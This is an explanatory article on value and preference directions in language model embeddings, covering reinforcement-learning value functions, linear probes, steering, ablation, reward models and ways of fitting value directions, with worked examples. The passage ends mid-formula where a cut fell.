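# Value and preference directions in language model embeddings

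## Background: value as a number and text as a vector

A value direction is a direction in a language model's vector space, chosen so that a text's position along it can serve as a measure of value. The idea combines two older ones. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, treats value as a single number assigned to a situation or an action. Language models represent each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and any direction in the vector space gives each text a score. In this literature, "value" can mean how good the things described in a text are, or how likely the model is to succeed at its current task. The two meanings are easy to confuse because researchers use nearly the same mathematics for both.

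### Value in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner, or agent, starts in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and arrives in a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, written π. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The discounted sum of all the rewards to come is the return. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, define the value of a state as the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows π:

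V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, π]

The E stands for an average over all the ways events might go, weighted by their probability. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation with the first action fixed at a and the policy in charge afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π]

Suppose an agent can pick a fruit unripe now, for a reward of 4, or wait one step and pick it ripe, for a reward of 10. The game ends when the fruit is picked. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, picking now has an action value of 4, and waiting has 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the policy waits three times in four, the state's value V(s) is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.75. If the agent always waited, V(s) would be 9, even though the rewards are the same. So V(s) depends on the agent's policy as well as the state, and it includes all future rewards, whereas a reward covers a single step.

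Language models fit this scheme fairly naturally. Xiao and Zhu take the state to be the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action to be the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy to be the model's probabilities for that token. The reward often arrives only when the answer is complete. With no discounting, the value of an unfinished answer is then its expected final reward. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates this value by stopping the model midway, having it finish the answer 20 separate times, and averaging the rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and 14 of the 20 are correct, the unfinished answer has an estimated value of 0.7.

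Doing this throughout training takes too much computation, so some training methods add a critic, a second network that learns to output V directly. Chen and colleagues tried one on about 5,000 half-finished solutions to mathematics problems. On data new to the critic, its average error was 0.161 at best, compared with 0.164 for simply using the average reward over all the answers to the same problem, so V is evidently hard to learn. Their more general method gave similar value estimates to partial answers with similar internal vectors in the language model, and it beat the simple average in every domain they tested.

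### From text to vectors

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how a model computes those internal vectors. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary ("cat" might be 1777). A lookup table turns that number into a starting vector, often with more than a thousand coordinates, and the model adds information about the token's position. Each layer then computes an update, partly from the vectors of other tokens, and adds it to a running sum called the residual stream. The model uses the final vector at the last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

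An activation is the vector h at one layer and one token position. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans, and the two vectors diverge only as the layers add information from neighbouring words. The phrase "the model's representation of a sentence" is therefore incomplete without a layer and a token position, since a ten-token sentence in a model with 36 layers has 360 activations.

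A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole text. For the language model family *Neurograf v1* (2026), the developers got one from an ordinary language model by averaging the final-layer vectors over all the tokens and scaling the result to length 1. They trained the entire model further on text pairs drawn from a pool of about 1.2 million, so that related texts ended up with nearby vectors. The other common choice is to keep only the last token's vector, since in a model that reads left to right, only that vector can reflect the full text. The better choice varies, and the training method in *Text2Token* (2025) did better with the last token, while a rival method, LLM2Vec, did better with the average.

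A researcher can alter an activation partway through a model's computation and see what the model writes next. An embedding is its model's final output, so a researcher can score it but has no later computation to observe.

### Directions, projections and cosines

To turn a vector h into a score, one picks a direction v and divides it by its length to get a unit vector v̂. The projection of h onto v̂ is the inner product h·v̂, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. In two dimensions, with v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of (5, 0) is 3 and the projection of (10, 0) is 6, because projection scales with the length of h. The cosine also divides by the length of h, so it depends only on the angle between h and v̂ and is 0.6 for both vectors.

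*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) scores sentences by the inner product, while *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) averages the cosine over a text's tokens. The choice makes no difference for embeddings already scaled to length 1.

Two directions with a cosine of zero are orthogonal, and moving a vector along one leaves its projection on the other unchanged. Braun calls directions that are not orthogonal entangled, and gives the example of steering a model towards positive sentiment, which also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. But a small cosine is weak evidence that two concepts are separate. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges,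 Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) fitted a sentiment direction to one layer of the small model GPT-2 in five ways. The five directions had cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, and none had a cosine above 0.024 with a random direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Projecting a text onto any direction gives a score, but whether the score means something depends on how the model arranges its information. Researchers usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property a researcher might want to measure, and one vector can represent many features at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a picture-postcard mountain, whose activation lies far along the directions for tallness, symmetry and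 "peak", and perhaps also for "Matterhorn".

The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Even for word vectors, the evidence was mixed. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

The hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, is false because language models place the days of the week around a circle, and the numbers they use for two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version, that some features are linear directions, has support from cases such as sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. But it is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample was never one of the "some". Lee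 and colleagues propose testing the claim for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

How a feature is defined can determine whether it can be read accurately from a model's activations. Researchers trained a small GPT model on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations. Classifying stones as black or white gave 62–75% accuracy, while classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent gave 99%. A search for value could fail for the same reason, because a model might have a clean direction for "good for the person in the story" but none for "good".

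There is reason to expect value to be one of the easier features to represent as a direction, because it has two ends and a middle. Braun notes that for ordered features like size or sentiment, moving along the direction changes the meaning by degrees, at least up to a point. The theoretical support is weaker, because the mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only a model's last layer, while experiments keep finding the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list why this happens as an open problem.

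### Reading, adding and removing

Researchers test a direction with three kinds of experiment. The first is the linear probe, a formula w·h + b whose weights are fitted so that the output matches a known quantity, such as human ratings. (Researchers can also fit a direction in other ways, for example by subtracting the average activation for bad examples from the average for good ones.) If the probe predicts well on new texts, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can read, but the model may not use it.

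To find that out, researchers interfere with the model while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h ← h + αv̂

The size of α sets how strongly steering pushes the activations, and its sign sets which way. Tigges and colleagues gave a model the opening of a glowing film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed roughly coherent. This shows that adding the direction is enough to change behaviour. It is less certain that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, because a large α can push activations to values they would never otherwise reach. Braun also notes that strong steering degrades the text, and that its effect varies between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of the one intended.

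Directional ablation takes the direction out:

h ← h − (h·v̂)v̂

The bracket measures how much of h lies along v̂, and the formula subtracts that much. With v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) again, (5, 0) becomes (3.2, −2.4), whose projection on v̂ is zero. If a behaviour disappears after the ablation, the model needed the direction to produce it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablated the direction at all 80 layers of its model, because later layers can add the component back after a removal at a single layer. It also ablated a random direction as a control, without which ablation results mean little. In one half of the data, the random ablation changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions but left the studied behaviour intact.

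Tigges and colleagues found that ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy on one-sentence film reviews. With that loss, a model that started at 90% on a two-way choice would fall to about 60%.

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) reports that removing a valence direction (valence is general goodness or badness) cut sentiment accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points in three models, compared with at most 0.88 for random directions. This accuracy was measured with a separate classifier that Radwan had trained on the models' unaltered activations, so the drop shows that the classifier needed the direction but leaves open whether the models did. The steering results give some reason to doubt that they did. Adding the direction had no detectable effect on what Qwen models wrote, even though a Qwen model had the largest drop in accuracy. It also had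 no detectable effect on Gemma models, though it did steer Llama and Mistral models.

A direction found by a probe can also fail at steering for a purely geometric reason. A probe finds the direction that best reads a feature out, while steering requires the direction in which the model stores it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that these two directions can be almost perpendicular unless the lengths of both vectors stay close to 1.

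Cho and colleagues found that ordinary ablation of their moral direction had no reliable effect even on moral ratings, perhaps because the models store the information more than once. So they subtracted twice the component, h − 2(h·v̂)v̂, which turns a projection of 3 into −3. This worked, but it tests something different from ablation, because the later layers receive a good deed with the score of a bad one instead of no score.

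### Two senses of value

These methods work the same way whatever the direction stands for. In the first sense, value is the goodness of what a text describes. Cho and colleagues, building on an earlier proposal to treat value as part of a text's meaning, define it as a position on a particular kind of evaluative scale, such as moral or economic. On a moral scale from −10 to 10, people gave an average of 9.05 to a sentence about donating a kidney to a stranger and −9.57 to one about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. A moral value direction should rank the two sentences in the same order as people did. A model can represent value in this sense without having a goal or doing anything beyond processing text.

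In the second sense, which Jiang and colleagues use, value is the likelihood that the model's ongoing strategy will achieve its goals. This is V(s) with success as the reward. What the text describes matters only to the extent that it affects the task. A model halfway through a convincing murder scene for a crime novel should score low in the first sense and high in the second. The reverse should hold for a model writing a thank-you letter badly.

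One of their experiments suggests that the direction they found in Qwen3-8B belongs to the second sense. They trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. The preferred word had the highest projection of all the options in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. This modest rise appeared only when the word was in the model's own answer, not when it was in the user's prompt. Steering to raise an option's score in the prompt also didn't make the model pick it more often. If the direction represented how desirable grapefruit is, the projection should have risen in both places.

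## How a value function can become a direction

The simplest way to store a value function is a table with one row for each state. That works for a small board game, but the table has no value for a state without a row. People can evaluate events they have never considered. For example, they can tell at once that it would be annoying if a neighbour's parrot learned to imitate a smoke alarm. No table could list every event people can evaluate, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ strings of ten words, and even the tiny fraction that make sense are too many.

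### From a table to a weighted sum

Reinforcement learning has a standard way round this problem. It describes each state by a list of features, φ(s), and computes the value as a weighted sum of them:

V(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Suppose an agent gathers fruit and values each fruit by two features, its sweetness and its distance in minutes. With weights w = (1, −0.5), a fruit of sweetness 8 that is 4 minutes away has a value of 8 − 2 = 6. A fruit of sweetness 5 that is 2 minutes away has a value of 5 − 1 = 4, even if the agent has never come across one like it.

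The agent learns the weights from experience. After visiting a state and observing the return G, it moves w by a small multiple (η) of its error:

w ← w + η(G − w·φ(s))φ(s)

If the first fruit brings a return of 7 instead of the predicted 6, and η = 0.01, the weights become (1.08, −0.46). The value of the second fruit rises from 4 to 4.48, although the agent never went near it. In general, the value of another state s′ changes by η times the error times φ(s)·φ(s′), so what the agent learns about one state carries over to states with similar features. A table is the special case in which every state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The inner product of two different states' feature vectors is then zero, so experience with one state does not change the value of the other.

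A designer has to choose the features, and a weighted sum counts each one separately. Salt improves soup and ruins coffee, but a sum over the features "salt", "soup" and "coffee" has only one weight for salt. The designer would have to add a feature for salted coffee and another for every other combination that matters.

A language model's embedding goes a long way towards solving this. Let φ(x) be the embedding of a text x. Nobody picks its coordinates by hand, and the network that computes them is nonlinear, so "I put salt in my coffee" gets a vector that is more than the sum of its words. The value is still w·φ(x), but w is now a vector in the embedding space. If ŵ is the unit vector that points the same way, then

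w·φ(x) = |w| (ŵ·φ(x))

so the value of a text is its projection onto ŵ, multiplied by a constant. The direction determines how texts rank, and the length of w only sets the units. Every text gets a score, including texts that have no value in any ordinary sense, such as "the square root of 81".

The scores of two texts can differ by at most |w| times the distance between their embeddings. If an embedding model puts "she returned the wallet" and "she kept the wallet" very close together because both are about wallets, their scores can differ much only if w is very long, and a long w also magnifies irrelevant differences between texts.

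Still, some embeddings seem to have a single direction that tracks wellbeing. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) took the leading principal component of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the direction along which the embeddings vary most. They used it to predict which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it. Predictions from this direction alone were correct 73.9% of the time, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large, an older language model trained on the full dataset.

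### The value-as-semantics proposal

In *Value as Semantic Embedding*, a paper for a 2023 workshop on AI and moral psychology, Leshinskaya and Chakroff generalized this construction into a proposal they call value-as-semantics. They propose to place the numbers that represent value inside a large semantic embedding, for which they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The input is any natural-language expression, and the output is an amount of value, meaning the goodness of what the text describes. The proposal therefore has the form of a value function but does not yet include expected future reward.

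Cho and colleagues, including Leshinskaya, later compared value to attributes like colour and size. If the embedding of "elephant" reflects how big elephants are, the embedding of a kind deed may similarly reflect its moral goodness.

A value function built on an embedding starts with a representation that already relates wallets to money, theft and inconvenience, whereas a conventional one has to learn what a wallet is worth from scratch, through rewards. A direction fitted to a few dozen sentences can therefore give sensible scores to sentences quite unlike them. Leshinskaya and Chakroff see such a value function as a possible part of a full model of how people plan actions and reason about morality. For instance, a planner could describe the likely outcome of each available action in words, embed the descriptions, and pick the action whose outcome scores highest. The planner would still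 need some other way to predict the outcomes, since the embedding would only be used to evaluate them.

The proposal assumes that value can be separated from the rest of a text's meaning, so that a high score reflects goodness and not, say, formality or length. It also assumes that different kinds of value can be told apart, so that an agent can distinguish what is right from what is pleasant. The 2023 paper found support for the first assumption but a serious problem with the second, because its moral scores were high for mere good luck.

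There is evidence that value can be separated from other meaning, but the tests were fairly easy to pass. Leshinskaya and Chakroff tested moral and self-interested value against one control attribute and could separate both from it. Cho and colleagues used three controls (the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather) and found no significant correlation with any of their value directions. But few people would expect an animal's size to be related to its moral value. The attributes most likely to affect a value score are those that accompany value in ordinary writing, such as politeness, social status or how common a word is.

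Geometry also makes a value direction likely to pick up some related attributes, because attributes that go together in human language tend not to have orthogonal directions. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that moving a token's vector along one semantic direction also shifts its position on related ones, in proportion to the cosine between the directions. If the cosine is 0.3, for example, moving the vector 10 units along one direction raises its projection on the other by 3.

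### Reward models already have this form

Chatbot developers had been building value functions of this shape for practical reasons. To train a chatbot on human judgements, they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number for how good the response is. During training, they reward the chatbot for responses with high scores.

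Most reward models are language models without the last part, which computes the next-token probabilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual replacement, which takes the activation at the last token and passes it through a small linear layer with one output. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models to judge cultural propriety, writes this out as

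r(x, y) = w·h + b

where x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the activation at the last token, and b is a constant. This is the linear value function again, with h in the place of φ. The design is the same at very different sizes. *CRISP* used it on models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) on one with 72 billion.

This approach differs from value-as-semantics in two ways. First, *CRISP* starts w at random and then trains the whole network along with it, so training can improve the scores by moving the activations as well as by turning w. Training therefore builds the direction, whereas Leshinskaya and Chakroff were looking for one that an embedding already contained. Second, the number measures how good a text is as a response, which need not match how good the things in it are. For example, a clear and accurate summary of a massacre should get a high reward.

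Some reward models have no single direction. *OR Else* (2026) keeps its language model fixed and replaces the linear layer, which would need 2,049 parameters, with a small nonlinear network of about a million. In such a network, the change to h that raises the score fastest differs from one text to the next.

### One comparison, step by step

Human comparisons only reveal which response won, so the training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

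P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores 1 higher, it is 73%. When A was in fact preferred, the loss for that comparison is −log σ(r_A − r_B), which is small if the model scored A well above B.

Take activations with just two coordinates, h_A = (2, 1) and h_B = (1, 3), and start with w = (0.4, 0.6) and b = 1. The scores are

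r_A = 0.8 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.4

r_B = 0.4 + 1.8 + 1 = 3.2

The model ranks B higher, but the human judge preferred A. The difference r_A − r_B is −0.8, so the model gave the actual outcome a probability of σ(−0.8) = 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. To reduce it, training moves w along the difference between the two activations:

w ← w + η(1 − σ(r_A − r_B))(h_A − h_B)

With a large step of η = 0.5, the change is 0.5 × 0.69 × (1, −2), and the new weights are about (0.745, −0.09). Now r_A is 2.4 and r_B is 1.475. The model gives A a 72% chance of winning, and the loss has fallen to 0.33. (To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves the activations fixed.)

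The factor 1 − σ(r_A − r_B) determines how much weight each comparison gets. It is 0.05 when the winner already leads by 3, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and 0.95 when the winner trails by 3. It is therefore largest for pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, where a correction is most useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this formula but incorrectly describes the factor as largest for responses with similar scores.

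In the example, A's score did not change, and the whole improvement came from lowering B's. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so the constant b cancels out. *OR Else* concludes that the zero of the scale is arbitrary, so a negative reward does not mean that a response is bad. Both responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, so one could add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 5 from every response to another without changing the loss. The comparisons therefore give no direct information about whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to a different one. This is a serious problem for a measure of value, since an agent choosing between a holiday and a hospital visit needs both on one scale.

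Developers train the model only on comparisons but then use it to score single responses, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes. One has to test whether those scores make sense for texts that were never in any comparison.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. There were about 256,000 answers for each model built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for each built on Meta's Llama 3. At least one of the ten scores several objectives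 separately before combining them, so the results apply to reward models broadly, not just those with a single w.

The highest-scoring tokens look reasonable. A small Gemma model gave its highest scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope", and a small Llama model from the same developer put "freedom" first. The average score over all tokens was −30.4 for one model and +16.6 for another, which reflects the arbitrary zero point of the scores.

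The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words and slurs, and the Llama model mostly to scraps of code. But both also gave very low scores to ordinary names for groups of people. In the Llama model, "homosexuals" came second from last, below "raping". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear more often in the rejected responses of the training data, because many of those responses are hateful, and that the models learned to penalize the words themselves. They did not test this, but it fits their search for the lowest-scoring short strings. "Jews" appeared in the answers to both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", which looks more like a penalty for mentioning a group than a judgement about it.

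The researchers compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users about more than 7,300 items. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On average, τ was 0.29 between a model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, this means that a model and the website's users agreed on about 64% of pairs, and two models on about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

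| Item | Human rank | Average rank across models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Black people | about 202 | 6,591 |

Some of this disagreement comes from how the users' rankings were collected. The users chose to visit the site, saw pictures, and answered a vague question. They ranked "Universe" first, which suggests that many of them were judging importance. The models were asked about greatness, and "Unconditional love" came first in five cases out of ten. The models' low ranking of "Black people" is harder to explain this way, as is the extent of their disagreement with one another, which included one model ranking "Sports bra" first.

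In the same study, many tokens scored badly as answers to both the question about "the best thing ever" and the one about "the worst thing ever", and a few scored well on both, among them evasive answers such as "depends". The models also drew finer distinctions among positive words when the question was about the best thing, and on average among negative words when it was about the worst. These results don't fit a reward that measures a fixed amount of goodness, because "love" would then score about the same whatever the question. They also don't fit a reward that measures only how well a word answers the question, because the ranking for the worst thing would then be roughly the reverse of the ranking for the best.

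More frequent words also got higher scores as answers to the "best" question in all ten models. Once the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in only two models for that question, but in eight for the "worst" question. Formatting probably matters as well. For the Gemma model, the best single-token answer to the "greatest" question was "LOVE", which scored 4.56. A search over three-token strings found that the word "LIFE" with a full stop and the asterisks that mark bold type scored 9.45. OpenAI warns more generally on its alignment blog that reward models can pick up superficial stylistic preferences and accidents of labelling.

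Some of a reward model's value biases come from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared how reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and words about relationships, such as "friends" and "family". Across 27 positively worded prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked the relationship words higher. The original language models' probabilities for these words showed the same split before any training on human comparisons. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

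The main appeal of value-as-semantics is that an embedding brings a great deal of knowledge to a value function. But it also brings biases that nobody chose, and two researchers who fit a direction to the same human judgements in different embeddings may get different values.

### What a sentence leaves out

Even a direction that perfectly matched human judgements of desirability would not be a value function in the reinforcement learning sense. V(s) is defined only for a given policy, a given horizon (how far ahead to count rewards, or how steeply to discount them) and a given choice of whose rewards to count, and a sentence usually specifies none of these.

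A value direction gives the sentence "I started a course of dental treatment" one score, but the return from starting treatment depends on several assumptions. If the first appointment has a reward of −4 for the patient and each of the next ten months without toothache has a reward of +1, then with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 the return is −4 + 5.86 = 1.86, so starting was good for the patient. With a discount factor of 0.5, the return is about −3. If the patient's policy is to skip the later appointments and the relief lasts only two months, the return is −2.29 even with a discount factor of 0.9. For the dentist, who gets a fee, the return is positive in every case. Nothing in the embedding determines which of these returns the score should match.

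Value functions also have to be consistent over time. The value of a state must equal the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

This is why waiting for the ripe fruit in the earlier example was worth 9 and not 10. If a direction is fitted to how good sentences seem, there is no reason to expect it to score "I am waiting next to an unripe pear" nine-tenths as high as "I am eating a ripe pear". Most people would probably rate the waiting as neutral.

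One can reply that human judgements of desirability already take the future into account. Losing a wallet is bad almost entirely because of its consequences, and people don't need to work those out each time. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala proposed something similar about human values in general. He argued that the usual notion of preference is inadequate as a definition of values, and defined them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. If he is right, people rate sentences by the returns they have learned to expect from experience, and a direction fitted to those ratings is a rough copy of those expectations. This seems plausible for familiar events. But the copy would average over many people with different lives and reflect only the typical consequences of an event, so it wouldn't account for how little losing a wallet matters to someone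 who has just cancelled all the cards in it.

Reward models have an advantage here because chatbot training supplies what a sentence leaves out. The policy is the chatbot's own, the horizon is the end of the response, and the reward is the score. The score of a finished response is therefore exactly the return for producing it, even if it is a poor measure of human values. But an ordinary reward model does not learn the value of an unfinished response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard loss uses only the output at the final token. The same w also gives a number at every earlier token, but training never compares those numbers with how the response turns out, so finding a direction for expected success partway through a task takes a different method.

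## Finding a value direction and scoring a sentence with it

To find a value direction in an existing embedding, a researcher needs some texts of roughly known value and a rule for turning their vectors into a direction. Researchers use several such rules, which can give quite different directions for the same texts. Value here means the goodness of what a text describes, the first of its two senses.

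### Anchor words

The simplest way to find a direction is to pick words for the two ends of a scale and subtract their vectors. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, used this method to rank things by features such as size and danger, with GloVe vectors of 300 coordinates per word. For size, they chose "large", "big" and "huge" at one end and "small", "little" and "tiny" at the other. They subtracted each small word's vector from each large word's vector and averaged the nine differences. The inner product of this average with the vector for "horse" is an estimate of how big horses are.

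If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the vectors at one end and b₁, b₂ and b₃ those at the other, the average of the nine differences is the difference between the two averages:

(1/9) Σᵢ Σⱼ (gᵢ − bⱼ) = ḡ − b̄

Averaging helps because individual pairs of opposites give quite different directions. On average, the difference for one pair had a cosine of only 0.53 with the mean of the other eight differences, an angle of nearly 60 degrees.

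Grand and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and danger, with 25 raters for each. The median correlation was 0.47. It reached 0.94 for the gender of first names but was −0.15 for the cost of cities. Scores from the same direction could also match human ratings in one category but not in another, as happened with intelligence.

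Using only one end of each scale lowered the median correlation to 0.18 with words like "big" and to 0 with words like "small". Presumably "big" and "small" have a lot in common as frequent adjectives, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share.

For a value direction, the anchors could be "good", "wonderful" and "excellent" against "bad", "awful" and "terrible". This method needs only six words and no ratings, but it assumes that the two sets of anchors differ in little besides value.

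### When the anchors differ in topic

Whole sentences can serve as anchors too. If μ₊ is the average vector of the good texts and μ₋ that of the bad ones, the difference in means is

δ = μ₊ − μ₋

and a text's score is its projection onto δ.

In a simple example, an embedding has two coordinates. The first measures value and the second measures topic, such as how much a text is about money. A researcher who doesn't know this picks good anchors at (2, 1) and (2, 3), and bad anchors at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The averages are (2, 2) and (−2, 0), so their difference is δ = (4, 2). Its length is √20, or about 4.47, so the unit vector is (0.894, 0.447).

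"I won the lottery" lies at (1, 2) and scores 0.894 + 0.894 = 1.79. "I lost my wallet" lies at (−1, 2) and scores −0.894 + 0.894 = 0. The second sentence is as bad as the first is good, but it scores 0 because it is about money, and the good anchors were more about money than the bad ones. A neutral sentence at (0, −1) would score −0.45, so this direction ranks losing a wallet above a neutral event. Moving the zero point would not change the ranking, since it shifts every score by the same amount.

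Now suppose the researcher picks bad anchors at (−2, 1) and (−2, 3), which match the good ones on the second coordinate. Then δ = (4, 0), and the two sentences score 1 and −1.

A good way to get this balance is to write the anchors in matched pairs, such as "I found my keys" and "I lost my keys". The subtraction then cancels whatever the two sentences in a pair share (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

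The pairs also determine what the direction measures. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) pairs each of 240 sentences about moral matters, such as care or loyalty, with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Because these pairs contrast moral content with neutral content, the resulting directions measure whether a text raises a moral issue. A sentence about cruelty and a sentence about kindness could both score high. Finding a direction for moral value requires pairs that contrast good deeds with bad ones.

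### Correcting for other variation

Matching only removes the differences that a researcher has thought of. Another approach is to look at how the texts vary within each group. Good texts differ from one another in topic, length and style, and none of that variation is due to the label. The within-group covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies among texts with the same label, and which coordinates vary together. The linear discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, uses it to adjust the difference in means:

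w = Σ⁻¹δ

When the coordinates vary independently, this divides each coordinate of δ by its variance. A coordinate that varies widely among the good texts therefore gets little weight, even if the two groups differ in it on average.

With thousands of coordinates and only a few hundred texts, Σ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to every variance:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A very large λ leaves the direction of δ essentially unchanged, and a small λ applies nearly the full correction.

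In the unbalanced example, every anchor matches its group's average in the first coordinate and differs from it by exactly 1 in the second, so the variances are 0 and 1. With λ = 0.25, w = (4/0.25, 2/1.25) = (16, 1.6), which is about (0.995, 0.100) as a unit vector. The lottery now scores 1.19 and the wallet −0.80. Most of the leak is gone, even though the formula uses no topic labels.

The correction makes a big difference in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, varied λ in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each direction, they measured how often a random true answer to a question scored higher than a random false one, or a random positive review higher than a random negative one. This happened 96–98% of the time for the best directions, compared with 60–89% for plain δ. The best directions had a λ close to the average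 within-group variance.

A direction that reads a property well can be a poor one for steering. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why this happens when a model stores two features along overlapping directions. Suppose value lies along (1, 0) and topic along (0.6, 0.8). To read value regardless of topic, a probe has to be perpendicular to the topic direction, so it points along (0.8, −0.6). Adding that vector to an activation adds 1.25 units of value and removes 0.75 units of topic. The difference in means between high-value and low-value texts that are well matched on topic points along (1, 0). Adding this vector changes only value, but a score computed with it also depends partly on topic.

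Sadeghi and Becker tested this by steering with each direction. They set the strengths so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For both properties in all three models, the best steering directions were closer to δ than the best probes were. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers 21–64% as far as δ did. For sentiment, which is closer to value, the best probe did about as well as δ.

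Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made a similar comparison for wellbeing in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They fitted directions to pairs of scenarios in which one was more pleasant than the other. To test steering, they took the first half of 250 scenarios and had the model finish each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier judged which ending was more positive. Logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum to predict the probability of a label, was the most accurate at picking the better scenario, but its direction hardly changed the endings. The difference in means had the best overall results across their tests.

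These results leave it unclear how badly a probe for value steers. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from the formula above and warn that their results may not hold for trained logistic probes, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, someone who only wants to score sentences should usually apply the correction, while someone who wants to steer should start from δ.

The correction using Σ may not suit unfamiliar kinds of text, because Σ describes how one set of texts varies and another set may vary differently. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied it only to new statements from the same dataset and used plain δ for statements from other datasets.

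### Fitting a direction to ratings

Two groups of anchors contain no information about degree, so a mild inconvenience and a disaster count equally as "bad". With a numerical rating rᵢ for each text, a researcher can instead choose the w and b that minimize

Σᵢ (w·hᵢ + b − rᵢ)² + λ|w|²

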